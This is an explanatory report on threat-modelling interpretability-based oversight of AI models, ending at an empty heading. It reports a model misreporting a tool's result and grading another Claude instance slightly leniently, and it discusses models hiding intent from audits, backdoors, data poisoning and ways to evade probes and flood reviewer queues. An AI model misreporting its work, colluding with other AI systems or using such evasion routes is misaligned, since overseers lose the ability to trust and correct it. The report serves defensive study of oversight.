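# Where an adversary can intervene in interpretability-based oversight of AI models

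## What interpretability-based oversight is and what it relies on

Interpretability-based oversight means judging or monitoring an AI model by reading its internal activity, either alone or together with its outputs. It grew out of interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent. By 2026 the leading AI developers were using it to catch dangerous requests in live traffic and to look for hidden misbehaviour in models before release. Both uses give someone a reason to defeat it, and the ways to do so depend on how it works.

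### From tokens to activations

A large language model such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines each token's vector with information from earlier tokens, transforms the result, and adds the output to the vector that entered the layer, so the vector accumulates information from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It uses these scores to choose the next token, adds that token to the end of the text, and repeats the process.

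Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. A 1,000-token prompt in a 60-layer model produces 60,000 activation vectors, one for each token at each layer. That is far more than anyone wants to inspect, so developers choose which ones to use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) take one vector per token from a single layer near the middle of the model.

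Overseers examine a model's internals mainly because its text can leave out something that matters. Before a release, for example, Anthropic places Claude in simulated scenarios where it could do harm, and good behaviour there is much less informative if Claude is treating the scenario as a test. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of Claude's activations showed signs of test-awareness 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude's text never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% on real conversations from users who had opted in. Researchers can't check these figures against the truth, since there is no independent record of what a model internally represents, but they can check whether the measure changes as expected. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language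 Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that measured test-awareness fell when they rewrote the test inputs to be more realistic.

Interpretability-based oversight can also cost less. Kramár and colleagues point out that having a second language model read every exchange can double the cost if it is as capable as the first. The activations already exist by the time the model answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds a security reason, arguing that an attacker can trick a model's final output but will find it much harder to manipulate the internal representations. That may well be right on average, but it may not hold against an attacker who knows about the detector and works against it.

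### Monitoring and auditing

Monitoring runs continuously during deployment. A probe (a small detector that reads the model's activations) scores every exchange, and if the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or sends it on for closer review. The developer knows in advance what to look for, such as help with a cyberattack, but needs a result within moments and can spend very little on each exchange. The person trying to get past the monitor is usually a user.

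In an audit, people or AI agents study one model at length before release, looking for behaviour nobody has specified in advance, such as a concealed goal. They can use slow, resource-intensive tools. The adversary may be the model itself or someone who tampered with its training.

Monitoring and auditing overlap in practice. While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tracked internal signals of test-awareness across its training environments, and this monitoring produced evidence for an audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the safety document released with it, reports that one class of these signals fired for genuine reasons on about 1 in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts (records of training by reward).

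### The tools

A probe is a small classifier that developers train on activations to detect one property. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results, which takes almost no compute compared with running the model.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A feature might respond to mentions of Russia or to mistakes in code. A person or another model has to work out these labels from the texts on which each feature is most active, because the network does not supply them.

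An activation oracle is a language model that researchers fine-tune to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in words. Researchers must train it on examples where they already know the right answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that using it on anything else relies on generalisation.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids that requirement. It is a pair of language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, but a description can allow a fairly close one and still contain false statements.

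The free-text "activation oracles" in the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 appear to be the tool that Anthropic's researchers were calling an NLA by May.

### Who uses them

Google DeepMind runs probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect cyber-offensive requests, according to Kramár and colleagues. In Claude, a linear probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a combination of detectors that uses more compute. This arrangement is known as a cascade. Anthropic reports that the full system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of one model's traffic.

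OpenAI's best-documented use of interpretability-based oversight is internal. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared in August, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and preliminary evidence that an upcoming OpenAI model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. It describes "activation classifiers", detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and flag concerns for automated investigators to examine. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for all models above a certain capability, and for any use of Astra with tools. OpenAI reports an overhead of roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, but this includes the investigators, so the overhead of the classifiers alone is unclear.

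Anthropic's system cards are the fullest public record of auditing. The Opus 4.6 card, for example, describes an automated audit that found a pattern of the model misreporting its tools' results. In one example, investigators rigged a tool to return 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

From the output alone, this could be a lie or a mistake. Features related to deception were active, which at first suggested a lie. The researchers then computed an attribution graph, a map of which features cause others to activate in producing an output. It showed one mechanism carrying the tool's answer forward and a competing one carrying an answer the model had already worked out while reading the question. The second mechanism determined the output, so the substitution did not come from an intent to deceive. But deception features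 became active just after the false report, and the free-text tool, applied to the same place, produced "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." Anthropic concluded that the model had inserted the number for a benign reason and then registered its own report as misleading.

Neither the transcript nor the feature labels would have been enough to reach that conclusion. Researchers had to use several tools and be willing to doubt the first interpretation.

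### The five links and what each assumes

The misreported result began with a snapshot of the model and a test input. Tools turned the model's activations into something readable, people interpreted it, and the public read their interpretation in a document. A reassuring result, such as "we found no sign of hidden goals", depends on an assumption about each part of this process.

For *weights and training*, oversight assumes that the inspected model is the one that will run, and that training has not disconnected what the model's activations seem to show from what it will do. Even ordinary practice can fall short of the first assumption. The analysis of internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model from September, took all its activations from an early snapshot. The second assumption is a bigger problem, because someone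 with access to the training data could plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. If an audit never includes the trigger, there may be nothing abnormal in the activations for it to detect.

*Inputs and probes* come next. A low probe score is reassuring only if the input resembles those the developer used to measure the probe's accuracy. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. This is distribution shift, where the data a detector is used on differs from its training data. Better probe designs handled long prompts, but they did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence.

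With *explanation tools*, the features or text must match what the activations encode and must not leave out the part that matters. NLA explanations sometimes include details that are not in the transcript. These errors are easy to catch by checking the transcript, but Anthropic acknowledges that errors about the model's reasoning would be harder to verify. Omission is the more serious problem when an investigation finds nothing wrong. Anthropic tested auditors on a misaligned model that it had deliberately trained to have a hidden motivation. With an NLA and without the training data, they uncovered the motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools. Most investigations therefore missed the motivation even with an NLA.

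The *readers*, meaning the people or AI agents who interpret the evidence, must look at the right part of it, understand it, and not be inclined to be lenient. The first reader is increasingly a model. For Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator read transcripts with the help of an NLA, Claude grouped the findings, and humans reviewed the groups. In a separate test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour slightly more leniently when told that another instance of Claude was responsible. The difference was 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, which is too small to worry about for now.

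Finally, *reporting channels* must carry a finding to someone with the power to act, in time and without losing the important parts. OpenAI's monitors report to staff, who are expected to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a critical alert within 30 minutes. Audit findings are often reported in a published card, and outsiders depend on what the developer puts in it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In that card, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for test-awareness that shaped a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But the card gives little information on whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

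A reassuring finding is reliable only if all five assumptions hold, but an alarming finding that independent methods confirm can be reliable even if some other part of the chain is weak.

### Detection rate and false-positive rate

Two numbers describe how well a detector performs. The detection rate is the share of truly harmful cases that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% screens a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful (the figures are invented, but harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic):

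| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The monitor catches 90% of harmful exchanges, but fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. If every flag led to a refusal, the system would refuse about 10,000 innocent users. This is a main reason to use cascades, in which a flag from a detector that uses little compute leads only to a second check.

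A stricter threshold flags fewer cases, so false alarms fall and misses rise. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

Terminology varies between sources. "Recall" is another name for the detection rate, and the false-negative rate is 100% minus the detection rate. Anthropic also uses "detection rate" for the number of serious vulnerabilities that its red-teamers (people who attack a system on the developer's behalf) found per thousand attempts, in which case a lower rate is better.

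### Honest error and interference

Both rates are averages over a collection of test cases, and they are a good guide as long as the errors occur regardless of whether anyone benefits from them. For example, an NLA might name the wrong king when a text mentions a dynasty, or a probe might make more mistakes on long prompts. A developer can estimate how common such errors are and allow for them.

An adversary looks for the cases where the tool errs. If a detector misses one harmful request in 1,000, it will almost certainly catch someone who sends a single request. But an adversary who can send 1,000 different ones has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if the misses are independent, even though the detector's measured detection rate is still 99.9%. The adversary can then reuse whatever worked. Feedback on which attempts failed makes the search faster.

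For this reason, when Anthropic reported in 2025 that probes that need little compute did well on held-out test data, it advised adaptive red-teaming before accepting those results. In adaptive red-teaming, attackers adjust to the defence as they go, which an ordinary test set cannot capture.

The same caution applies to audits, but there the adversary may be the model being audited. Anthropic concedes in the Mythos 5.1 card that "a sufficiently clever model attempting to hide information about its intent or capabilities" could fool its assessments, and gives this as a reason for looking at internals. Auditors who read activations don't have to trust what the model writes, but they still have to ask who could have influenced the activations, or the tools and people that interpret them.

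## How to map the oversight system and name its adversaries

A threat model states what a system must protect, from whom, and what access each adversary has. Security engineers write one before they choose defences, because a defence that works against one adversary may be useless against another. An audit tool that reads activations might catch someone who slipped bad examples into the training data, but miss someone who can edit the weights after the auditors have calibrated the tool. Calling the audit "robust" has no definite meaning unless the auditors have written down which of these adversaries they hope to stop. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which deals with AI systems that predict how an environment will change, similarly argues that a claim that an attack works is meaningful only under an explicit threat model.

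### The procedure

The Threat Modeling Manifesto reduces threat modeling to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did enough. For interpretability-based oversight, it helps to split these into six steps.

1. State the claim that the oversight must support. "The model is safe" is too vague to test. "At this threshold, the probe flags at least 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks, even from users who rephrase after each refusal" names the tool, the behaviour, the performance and the adversary, so someone could show it to be false.
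2. Draw the data flows. List every component that produces, changes or carries evidence, and draw an arrow for everything that passes between them, including commands.
3. Mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parties with different rights.
4. List the threats at each component and each boundary.
5. Assign countermeasures. Each threat needs a measure, a person responsible for it and a way to test it. If there is no good measure, record that someone has accepted the risk, and who.
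6. Review the result, preferably with someone who did not draw the map, and repeat the review whenever the model, the tools or anyone's access changes.

A map of an oversight system has to start with the claim being judged, although most guides start with the diagram. The claim comes first because oversight produces a judgement, and the claim determines which parts of the company belong on the map.

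### A worked example from Germany

In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) carried out this exercise for human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. They argue that oversight creates new places to attack, because the staff who can correct or stop an AI system have far-reaching rights that an attacker would want. They therefore analyse oversight as if it were software.

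The data-flow diagram has six parts. Users send inputs to the AI system and receive its outputs, and can send reports directly to the oversight staff. The AI system sends the staff its operational parameters, and the staff send back interventions, such as a correction or a command to shut down. The staff pass the parameters to their own software, which returns advice. The staff report to a superior, such as the organisation's management, who sends them instructions. An external advisory board gives them guidelines.

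Of the five trust boundaries, one separates users from the AI system and another separates users from the staff. The other three separate the staff from the AI system, the superior and the advisory board. A boundary normally marks a difference in who may read data, write data or run programs. Ditz and colleagues also count the right to intervene, which is why the staff stand above the AI system.

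They then list what needs protecting. Some of it is familiar from any computer system: passwords, users' data, and the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the service. To these they add four requirements of effective oversight from earlier research:

- *Epistemic access*: the staff know enough about the AI system, and about the consequences of intervening, to recognise a problem.
- *Causal power*: they can actually change what the system does.
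- *Self-control*: they make their own decisions, which exhaustion or a threat can prevent.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to do the job properly. A bribe can undermine this, and so can bad working conditions.

The four requirements cover attacks that involve no hacking. For example, a reviewer who is threatened into dismissing an alert has a valid password and uses the software as designed.

Ditz and colleagues look for threats using STRIDE, a checklist of six categories whose initials form the name. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, except the one for repudiation, which follows the fuller account in Microsoft's guide to its threat-modelling tool. The third column draws on the German analysis, and the last column extends that analysis to oversight that reads activations.

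| Threat | Meaning | In human oversight | In interpretability-based oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | An attacker logs in with a staff member's password | Someone passes off a different model as the one the auditors examined |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | An attacker poisons training data to plant a backdoor | Someone alters a probe's threshold or the stored activations |
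| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A bribed staff member edits the log files | A reviewer dismisses an alert and no record shows who did it |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | An attacker intercepts traffic between the AI system and the staff | A user learns which features the monitor tracks |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | A flood of traffic disables the staff's software | Borderline requests fill the reviewers' queue |
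| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | A compromised AI system gains rights like the staff's and overrides them | A model under test gains write access to the code that scores it |

Ditz and colleagues propose six hardening measures. Intrusion detection looks for break-ins, encryption protects data in transit and in storage, and network management filters out floods of traffic. Transparency includes keeping an inventory of the AI system's components, which helps to trace a poisoned one. Staff training covers phishing, coercion, bribery, and how to report pressure through a secure channel. An independent red team attacks the whole arrangement before and after launch.

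They call these six measures a minimal set, and because they worked from an abstract system, they have no measurements of how much each one helps. They recommend that anyone with a real system estimate how easy each threat is to carry out and how much damage it would do. Most of the measures keep intruders out of accounts and networks, but interpretability-based oversight also needs accurate evidence, and encrypting a connection does not make the probe scores sent over it accurate. Only the component inventory and the red team do much to establish whether the evidence is right.

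### What to add when the evidence comes from activations

The German diagram has no trust boundary between the staff and their software. Ditz and colleagues note that sending the operational parameters straight to the software would not cross a new boundary either. That is reasonable for a dashboard showing error rates, but in interpretability-based oversight "the software" includes the code that records activations, the probes, the explanation tools and perhaps an AI agent that reads their output. Different suppliers may have built these, sometimes on different models. Each needs its own place on the map, with a boundary wherever the supplier or the rights change.

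*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, points out that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, which lets an attacker hide instructions in data. An AI investigator that reads transcripts and written explanations of activations has this weakness too. An outsider may have written the transcript, so the arrow leading to the investigator crosses a trust boundary even if the developer owns everything at both ends.

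The map should also record the model version each probe and explanation tool was calibrated on, and everyone who could have changed the weights since. Developers fit a probe to the activations of one model, and after an update the same activation values may mean something slightly different. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which deals with activation monitors for AI agents, treats monitors going stale after updates as a separate problem from their accuracy.

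That work is mainly about the difference between a score and a justified alarm. It points out that a detector can have an AUC of 0.998 without identifying malicious content, because it may have found something else that differs between the two groups being compared. (AUC measures how well scores separate two groups of cases, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.) It also notes that intervening on the advice of a critic with a score of 0.94 can make an agent less successful. The map should therefore record, for each probe, whether the score applies to a token, a message or a whole task, what the threshold is, and what happens when the score crosses it.

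A map of the oversight system needs to cover how the detector was built as well as how it runs, because anyone who can change the examples and labels used to build it can change what it detects. *MechAudit-40* (2026), a study of 40 kinds of attack on language models, separates these two stages. While searching for signs of an attack in the activations, the researchers know which attack they are looking at and can compare matched clean and attacked runs. In deployment, the detector has only a single run and a reference built from harmless cases to compare it with.

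Finally, the list of monitored features needs protection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, warns that if the features a monitor relies on become public, attackers may construct inputs that do not activate them. It recommends that researchers weigh this harm before publishing detailed analyses and work with developers to fix flaws first, but says the risk does not justify restricting interpretability research. Cryptographers design systems to stay secure even if the adversary knows how they work. Similarly, a developer can keep its list of features secret and still test the monitor against someone who knows what is on the list.

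### The adversaries and what they can reach

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers on generative AI by what they control, which may be some of the training data, the queries, the model's parameters, or resources such as web pages that the model will read. They separately classify attackers by how much they know about the system's workings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, a white-box attacker knows everything, and a grey-box attacker is in between. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the white-box assumption is very strong, and say the main reason to analyse it is to test a system against the worst case.

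Two more kinds of access matter for oversight. Tool access is the ability to change a probe, an explanation tool or its settings. Log access is the ability to read or alter the records that evidence passes through. Each of six adversaries can have some combination of query, data, weight, tool and log access.

An *outside user* wants an answer that the monitor is meant to prevent. Usually the user can only send queries, though these can include documents or web pages the user has prepared.

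A *supplier of training data* may be a contractor or a stranger. Developers collect text from a huge number of websites, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how attackers may be able to buy some of the domains listed in a dataset and replace their content.

A *supplier of a model or tool* delivers finished weights or software. The taxonomy cites research in which backdoors in a supplied model survived further training by the customer, including safety training.

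An *insider* already has legitimate rights and misuses them, because of a bribe, a threat or a grievance.

A *developer with an interest in a good result* already has access to the oversight system. It can choose easy test inputs, set a threshold after seeing the scores, or leave an awkward finding out of the published report. Even a team acting in good faith may make a dozen small judgement calls that favour a good result if it badly wants to release on time. In the German diagram, management sits at the top with the most rights, so a map drawn for the benefit of outsiders has to add someone management does not control.

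*The model itself* produces the activations and text that the overseers examine. Models also increasingly help run the oversight, as when a Claude-based investigator reads another Claude model's transcripts.

The table shows which of the five links each adversary can reach with each kind of access. "Training" stands for weights and training, "probes" for inputs and probes, "tools" for explanation tools, and "channels" for reporting channels. A dash means the adversary would not normally have that access.

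| Adversary | Query | Data | Weight | Tool | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user | Probes, readers | Training, if the developer trains on conversations | – | – | – |
| Supplier of training data | Probes, readers | Training; probes, if it supplies their examples | – | – | – |
| Supplier of a model or tool | Probes, readers | Training | Training, probes, tools | Probes, tools | Readers, if it hosts the tool and keeps its records |
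| Insider (depending on role) | Probes, readers | Training, probes | Training, probes, tools | Probes, tools | Readers, channels |
| Developer | Probes, through the choice of test inputs | Training, probes | Training, probes, tools | Probes, tools | Readers, channels |
| The model itself | Probes, tools and readers, through its activations and text | Training, if it writes or filters data | Training, if it can reach the training systems | Tools and readers, if it explains or investigates | Readers and channels, if it can edit logs |

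An adversary who can send queries can influence the reviewers, because they see the text that users write. An adversary with access to the weights can affect probes and explanation tools, because both depend on the activations of the model they were built for. Many of the entries for the model as an adversary apply only under certain conditions, and a developer can rule many of them out by denying the model certain permissions.

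Real adversaries can combine kinds of access, but tests often leave this out. *MechAudit-40* evaluates each attack in isolation and includes no adversary with the combined capabilities of several. A backdoor typically requires corrupting the training and later sending the trigger, so a dishonest data supplier who also opens an ordinary user account is more dangerous than a supplier or a user alone. An insider can also turn a black-box attacker into a grey-box one just by telling them which features the monitor tracks.

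### Whether to treat the model as an adversary

Including the model in the table leaves open whether to assume it is hostile. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates several reasons for assuming the worst, and these reasons require different tests.

One reason is that a model trying to pass an audit will look for any strategy the auditors overlooked, so blocking most strategies achieves little if a few remain open. Training doesn't optimise for deception, so the risk there depends on how common deceptive models are among those it might produce. If half of the possible models were fine, the developer would have about a 50% chance of getting a fine one.

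The same distinction separates accidental errors in oversight, which auditors can estimate and allow for, from errors that a model seeks out because it benefits from them.

Another reason is that a method which works against a strong adversary will also work against a weaker one or none at all, but the reverse isn't true. Cryptographers, for example, design for an eavesdropper who reads every message, even though they know that usually nobody is listening.

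Critics have long complained that security people take this too far. In the satirical essay *This World of Ours*, the computer systems researcher Mickens (2014) jokes that if they are right, the only provably safe thing to do is to stare at a horseshoe. He reduces all threat models to two, "Mossad or not-Mossad", and thinks a good password and some care with email are probably enough against the second (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Mickens on Security*, 2015). *Extreme Security* argues similarly that discussions of AI alignment often assume a mind with exactly the traits it needs to win, whereas people who ask for the best security usually want what is most likely to work against the opponent they will actually face.

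Assuming an all-powerful adversary doesn't help developers choose between interpretability methods, because every method fails against it. Suppose that a model knew every tool the auditors would use and could freely set its activations to any values. The auditors could then learn nothing from reading those activations. A natural language autoencoder would be no more useful than the tools it has outperformed at uncovering a hidden motivation, and a developer would have no reason to prefer it.

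Still, Mickens's advice suits people whose attackers will mostly move on to an easier target. A model under audit has no other target, and a user who gets past a monitor once can try the same method in every later conversation. The worst case therefore deserves more weight here than it does in choosing a password.

A better approach is to assume the worst within stated limits. *AgentCrypt* (2025), a paper on privacy between AI agents, assumes an adversary that has unrestricted control over the randomness a language model uses to pick its next tokens, and so in effect controls everything the model writes. But the adversary does not control the deterministic checks that ordinary code runs on the model's inputs and outputs. This limit lets a designer argue that the checks protect the data even against the worst outputs the model could produce.

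Only part of that guarantee applies to interpretability-based oversight. Ordinary code can ensure that the probe runs on every exchange, that nobody can delete a log entry, and that the model can't log in as a reviewer. But it can't ensure the probe's score is right, because the model computes the activations the probe reads.

It is reasonable to start by assuming that a capable model fully controls its text, controls its activations to some unknown degree, and has no control over the surrounding code. Security engineering has to make the last assumption true. Experiments can narrow the uncertainty about activations, including tests in which auditors look for a flaw that someone else has deliberately planted. Some uncertainty will remain, so it also makes sense to use several methods. An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes many largely independent lines of defence, including interpretability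 audits, red-teaming and monitoring after release. The benefit depends on how often the methods fail together.

### An invented deployment

In this invented example, a company runs an AI model that handles 10 million exchanges a day. A probe scores every exchange, and a second-stage classifier, which uses more compute, examines those the probe flags. Human reviewers look at the exchanges that both flag. Before each release, auditors conduct a white-box audit, with access to the model's weights and the ability to record its activations. A committee then decides whether to release the model.

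The company claims that its monitoring stops most requests for serious help with cyberattacks, including those from users who adapt, while refusing few harmless requests. It also claims that if the released model had a concealed goal of certain named kinds, the audit would probably have found it. These claims concern different adversaries and need separate maps.

The map for the audit starts with a contractor who delivers training examples. Engineers train the model on these examples and on web text, and save the weights in a file. Auditors load a copy of the file, run test inputs through the model and record the activations. An explanation tool from an outside supplier turns the activations into labelled features and text. AI agents read this output first and pick out suspicious cases for the human auditors to examine. The auditors then write a report for the release committee. If the committee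 approves, engineers copy the weights to the servers that handle public requests.

Trust boundaries lie between the contractor and the training team, between the tool's supplier and the auditors, between the explanations and the AI agents, between the auditors and the committee, and between the saved file and the servers. The last boundary matters because the auditors examined one copy of the model and the public will use another, so the report's findings apply to the public's copy only if the two are the same.

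The live map begins with a user's text. The model processes it, the probe scores the model's activations, and a high score sends the exchange to the second-stage classifier. If the classifier also flags it, the system withholds the answer and places the exchange in the reviewers' queue. Reviewers confirm or dismiss the flag and report serious patterns to the committee, which can restrict or withdraw the model. The boundaries are between the user and the model, the model and the probe, the user's text and the reviewers who read it, and the reviewers and the committee.

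One more arrow runs backwards, from the reviewers to the probe, because engineers use the reviewers' decisions as new training examples. This is sensible, but it lets users supply some of the probe's training data, which gives an outside user a form of data access that the table above doesn't list.

Adversaries can also exploit the volume of traffic. If the probe flags 1% of harmless exchanges, about 100,000 a day go to the classifier. If the classifier then flags 2% of those, reviewers receive 2,000 harmless exchanges a day along with the harmful ones. People who deliberately send borderline requests can make the queue much longer without breaking into anything. In STRIDE terms, this is denial of service against the reviewers' attention.

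The company can now fill in its list of threats. The copied weights could be tampered with, most likely by an insider with weight access. To counter this, the servers can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the file with the one the auditors recorded. Someone outside the team that copies the weights should be responsible for this check, and can test it by trying to load an altered file. To prevent flooding of the reviewers' queue, the company might limit how many flagged exchanges any one account can add, and test the limit with a simulated flood.

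Some entries will be harder to fill in. The release committee works for the company and may want a good result, and neither fingerprints nor rate limits address this conflict of interest. The company should record it as an open risk until someone outside the company can see the full audit report. It should also redo both maps when it updates the model, because the probe, the explanation tool and the audit were all based on the old weights.

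## How to check the model's weights and training

In the invented deployment, the public servers compared a fingerprint of the weights file with the one the auditors had recorded. That check catches a swapped or altered file, but it doesn't catch a backdoor that was there before the auditors opened the file, or show how the developer trained the model. An auditor therefore also has to ask whether the inspected model is the one people are using, whether someone planted behaviour in it, and whether the developer trained it against the detectors now meant to evaluate it.

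### Is the inspected model the one being served?

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash or fingerprint. Changing a single weight out of billions produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A digital signature shows who vouched for the file. The auditor signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

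Both methods work well for engineers who can open the file. A customer who only sends prompts can't compute the hash of weights they never see, so they must trust the company to have loaded the right ones. Trusted execution environments, or enclaves, offer the customer a way to check. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer, with encrypted memory, that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The chip measures the software loaded in the enclave and signs the measurement with a key that nobody can extract from the hardware. Anyone can check this signed statement, called an attestation, against the chip maker's public key.

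Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an auditing protocol on this basis. They assume that the developer won't share its weights, that the auditor will show its test questions only to a regulator, and that the audit runs on a third party's computers, which nobody trusts. The protocol has three stages:

1. *Preparation* (optional). The enclave starts from publicly known software, creates a pair of encryption keys and publishes an attestation that covers both the software and the public key. The developer checks the attestation and encrypts the model so that only this enclave can open it. The enclave compresses the model by storing each weight in fewer bits. It then publishes a second attestation, linking the hash of the compressed version to the hash of the original.
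2. *Audit*. A fresh enclave exchanges keys with both parties in the same way. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and data. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox, an isolated area from which code can't interfere with anything else, and produces one overall result. An attestation in a public log ties that result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data.
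3. *Use*. Another enclave fetches these attestations from the log. When the developer loads a model, the enclave computes its hash and stops if the hash doesn't match. Users send encrypted prompts, and each reply comes with an attestation linking the model, the audit result, the prompt and the reply. Someone who receives a harmful reply can take it to a regulator as proof that the audit missed something.

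Schnabl and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, using Amazon's enclaves and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 2.2 times the $2.61 cost of the same number of processor cores without an enclave. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for language models, cost $0.12 and produced 202 tokens a second, while the enclave produced fewer than two. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. At the listed prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs that support enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

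The model had to be compressed to fit in the enclave's limited memory. The protocol lets a developer audit the compressed version and serve the full one, on the grounds that the first approximates the second. The approximation may be good enough for a benchmark score, but a probe calibrated on the compressed model's activations could behave differently on the full model's. Auditors who rely on internals should therefore examine the version the public will get, or at least measure the difference. The protocol also lets only one aggregated result out of the enclave, which suits a fixed set of tests better than an open-ended investigation, in which auditors look at one finding before deciding what to try next.

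Every party also has to trust the maker of the secure hardware. Running the audit on several vendors' chips lets each party choose which attestation to believe, but then a flaw in any one chip could leak the weights.

*Attestable Audits* begins with finished weights. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, try to verify how the weights came about. Their system, AFTUNE, is for a client who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model on the client's data but never gets to see the resulting weights. The company might skip some of the training to save money, tamper with the data or edit the weights. Running all the training inside an enclave would prevent this, but it took 31 times as long even for a fairly small image model, and large language models don't fit. AFTUNE instead lets the training run on ordinary GPUs, gathers evidence along the way and checks a sample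 of it afterwards:

1. The client and the company agree on the data, the settings and the hash of the starting model.
2. They divide the training into a grid of blocks. One block might cover four neighbouring layers over eight consecutive training steps.
3. During training, the company saves the numbers at the edges of each block. These are the activations and gradients (the signals that determine how each weight changes) that pass between groups of layers, and the weights and other training state at the start and end of each group of steps. The company sends the client hashes of all these numbers, so it can't quietly change them later.
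4. After training, the client picks blocks to check. An enclave loads each of them, compares the saved numbers with the hashes, redoes the computation and checks that the results agree, allowing for small rounding differences.

The recorded output of each block is the recorded input of the next, so a company that fakes a result must leave at least one block whose recorded input doesn't produce its recorded output.

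Recording the evidence slowed training by 11% to 28% for a 14-billion-parameter language model and by 18% to 36% for an 8-billion-parameter one, with less slowdown for larger blocks. The evidence took up 131 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. Checking one block in an enclave took between 21 seconds and about two minutes.

The client is more likely to catch tampering that affects more blocks. If tampering affects *k* blocks and the client checks a random share *π* of all blocks, the chance of checking at least one affected block is about 1 − (1 − *π*)^*k*. The table gives Jin and colleagues' results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with 2,048 training examples and blocks of four layers by eight steps.

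| Tampering | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping 25% of the training steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisoning 10% of the data | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisoning 10% of the data | 10%, all where data enters the model | 97.8% |
| Replacing every layer at one step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
| Altering 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

Small edits to the weights are the hardest to catch. Someone can alter a tenth of the weights within a single four-layer block, so a client who checks half the blocks has only a 50% chance of finding the change. With two-layer blocks, the edit has to span two blocks, and the chance rises to about 75%. A small edit is also a plausible way to plant a backdoor, so a client worried about backdoors should probably check every block. On the paper's timings, checking them all would take roughly 1.7 hours of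 enclave time for a run that took 76 seconds to train, although the checks can run in parallel on many enclaves.

The client should also wait until training has finished before checking anything, because early checks give the company hints about which blocks the client prefers. AFTUNE can verify individual answers to users as well as training. For this, Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit precision, because rounding errors at lower precision are large enough to hide deliberate changes.

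These methods can verify which model is being used and how it was trained, but not that it behaves well. A backdoored model can be hashed and attested by an enclave like any other. If the client's own data contains poisoned examples, AFTUNE will confirm that the company faithfully trained on them. The checks do help an auditor narrow down who could have tampered with the model. If the hashes match and the training record passes verification, the auditor can rule out an insider who edits the weights after the audit, but not the supplier of the training data.

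### Did someone plant behaviour in it?

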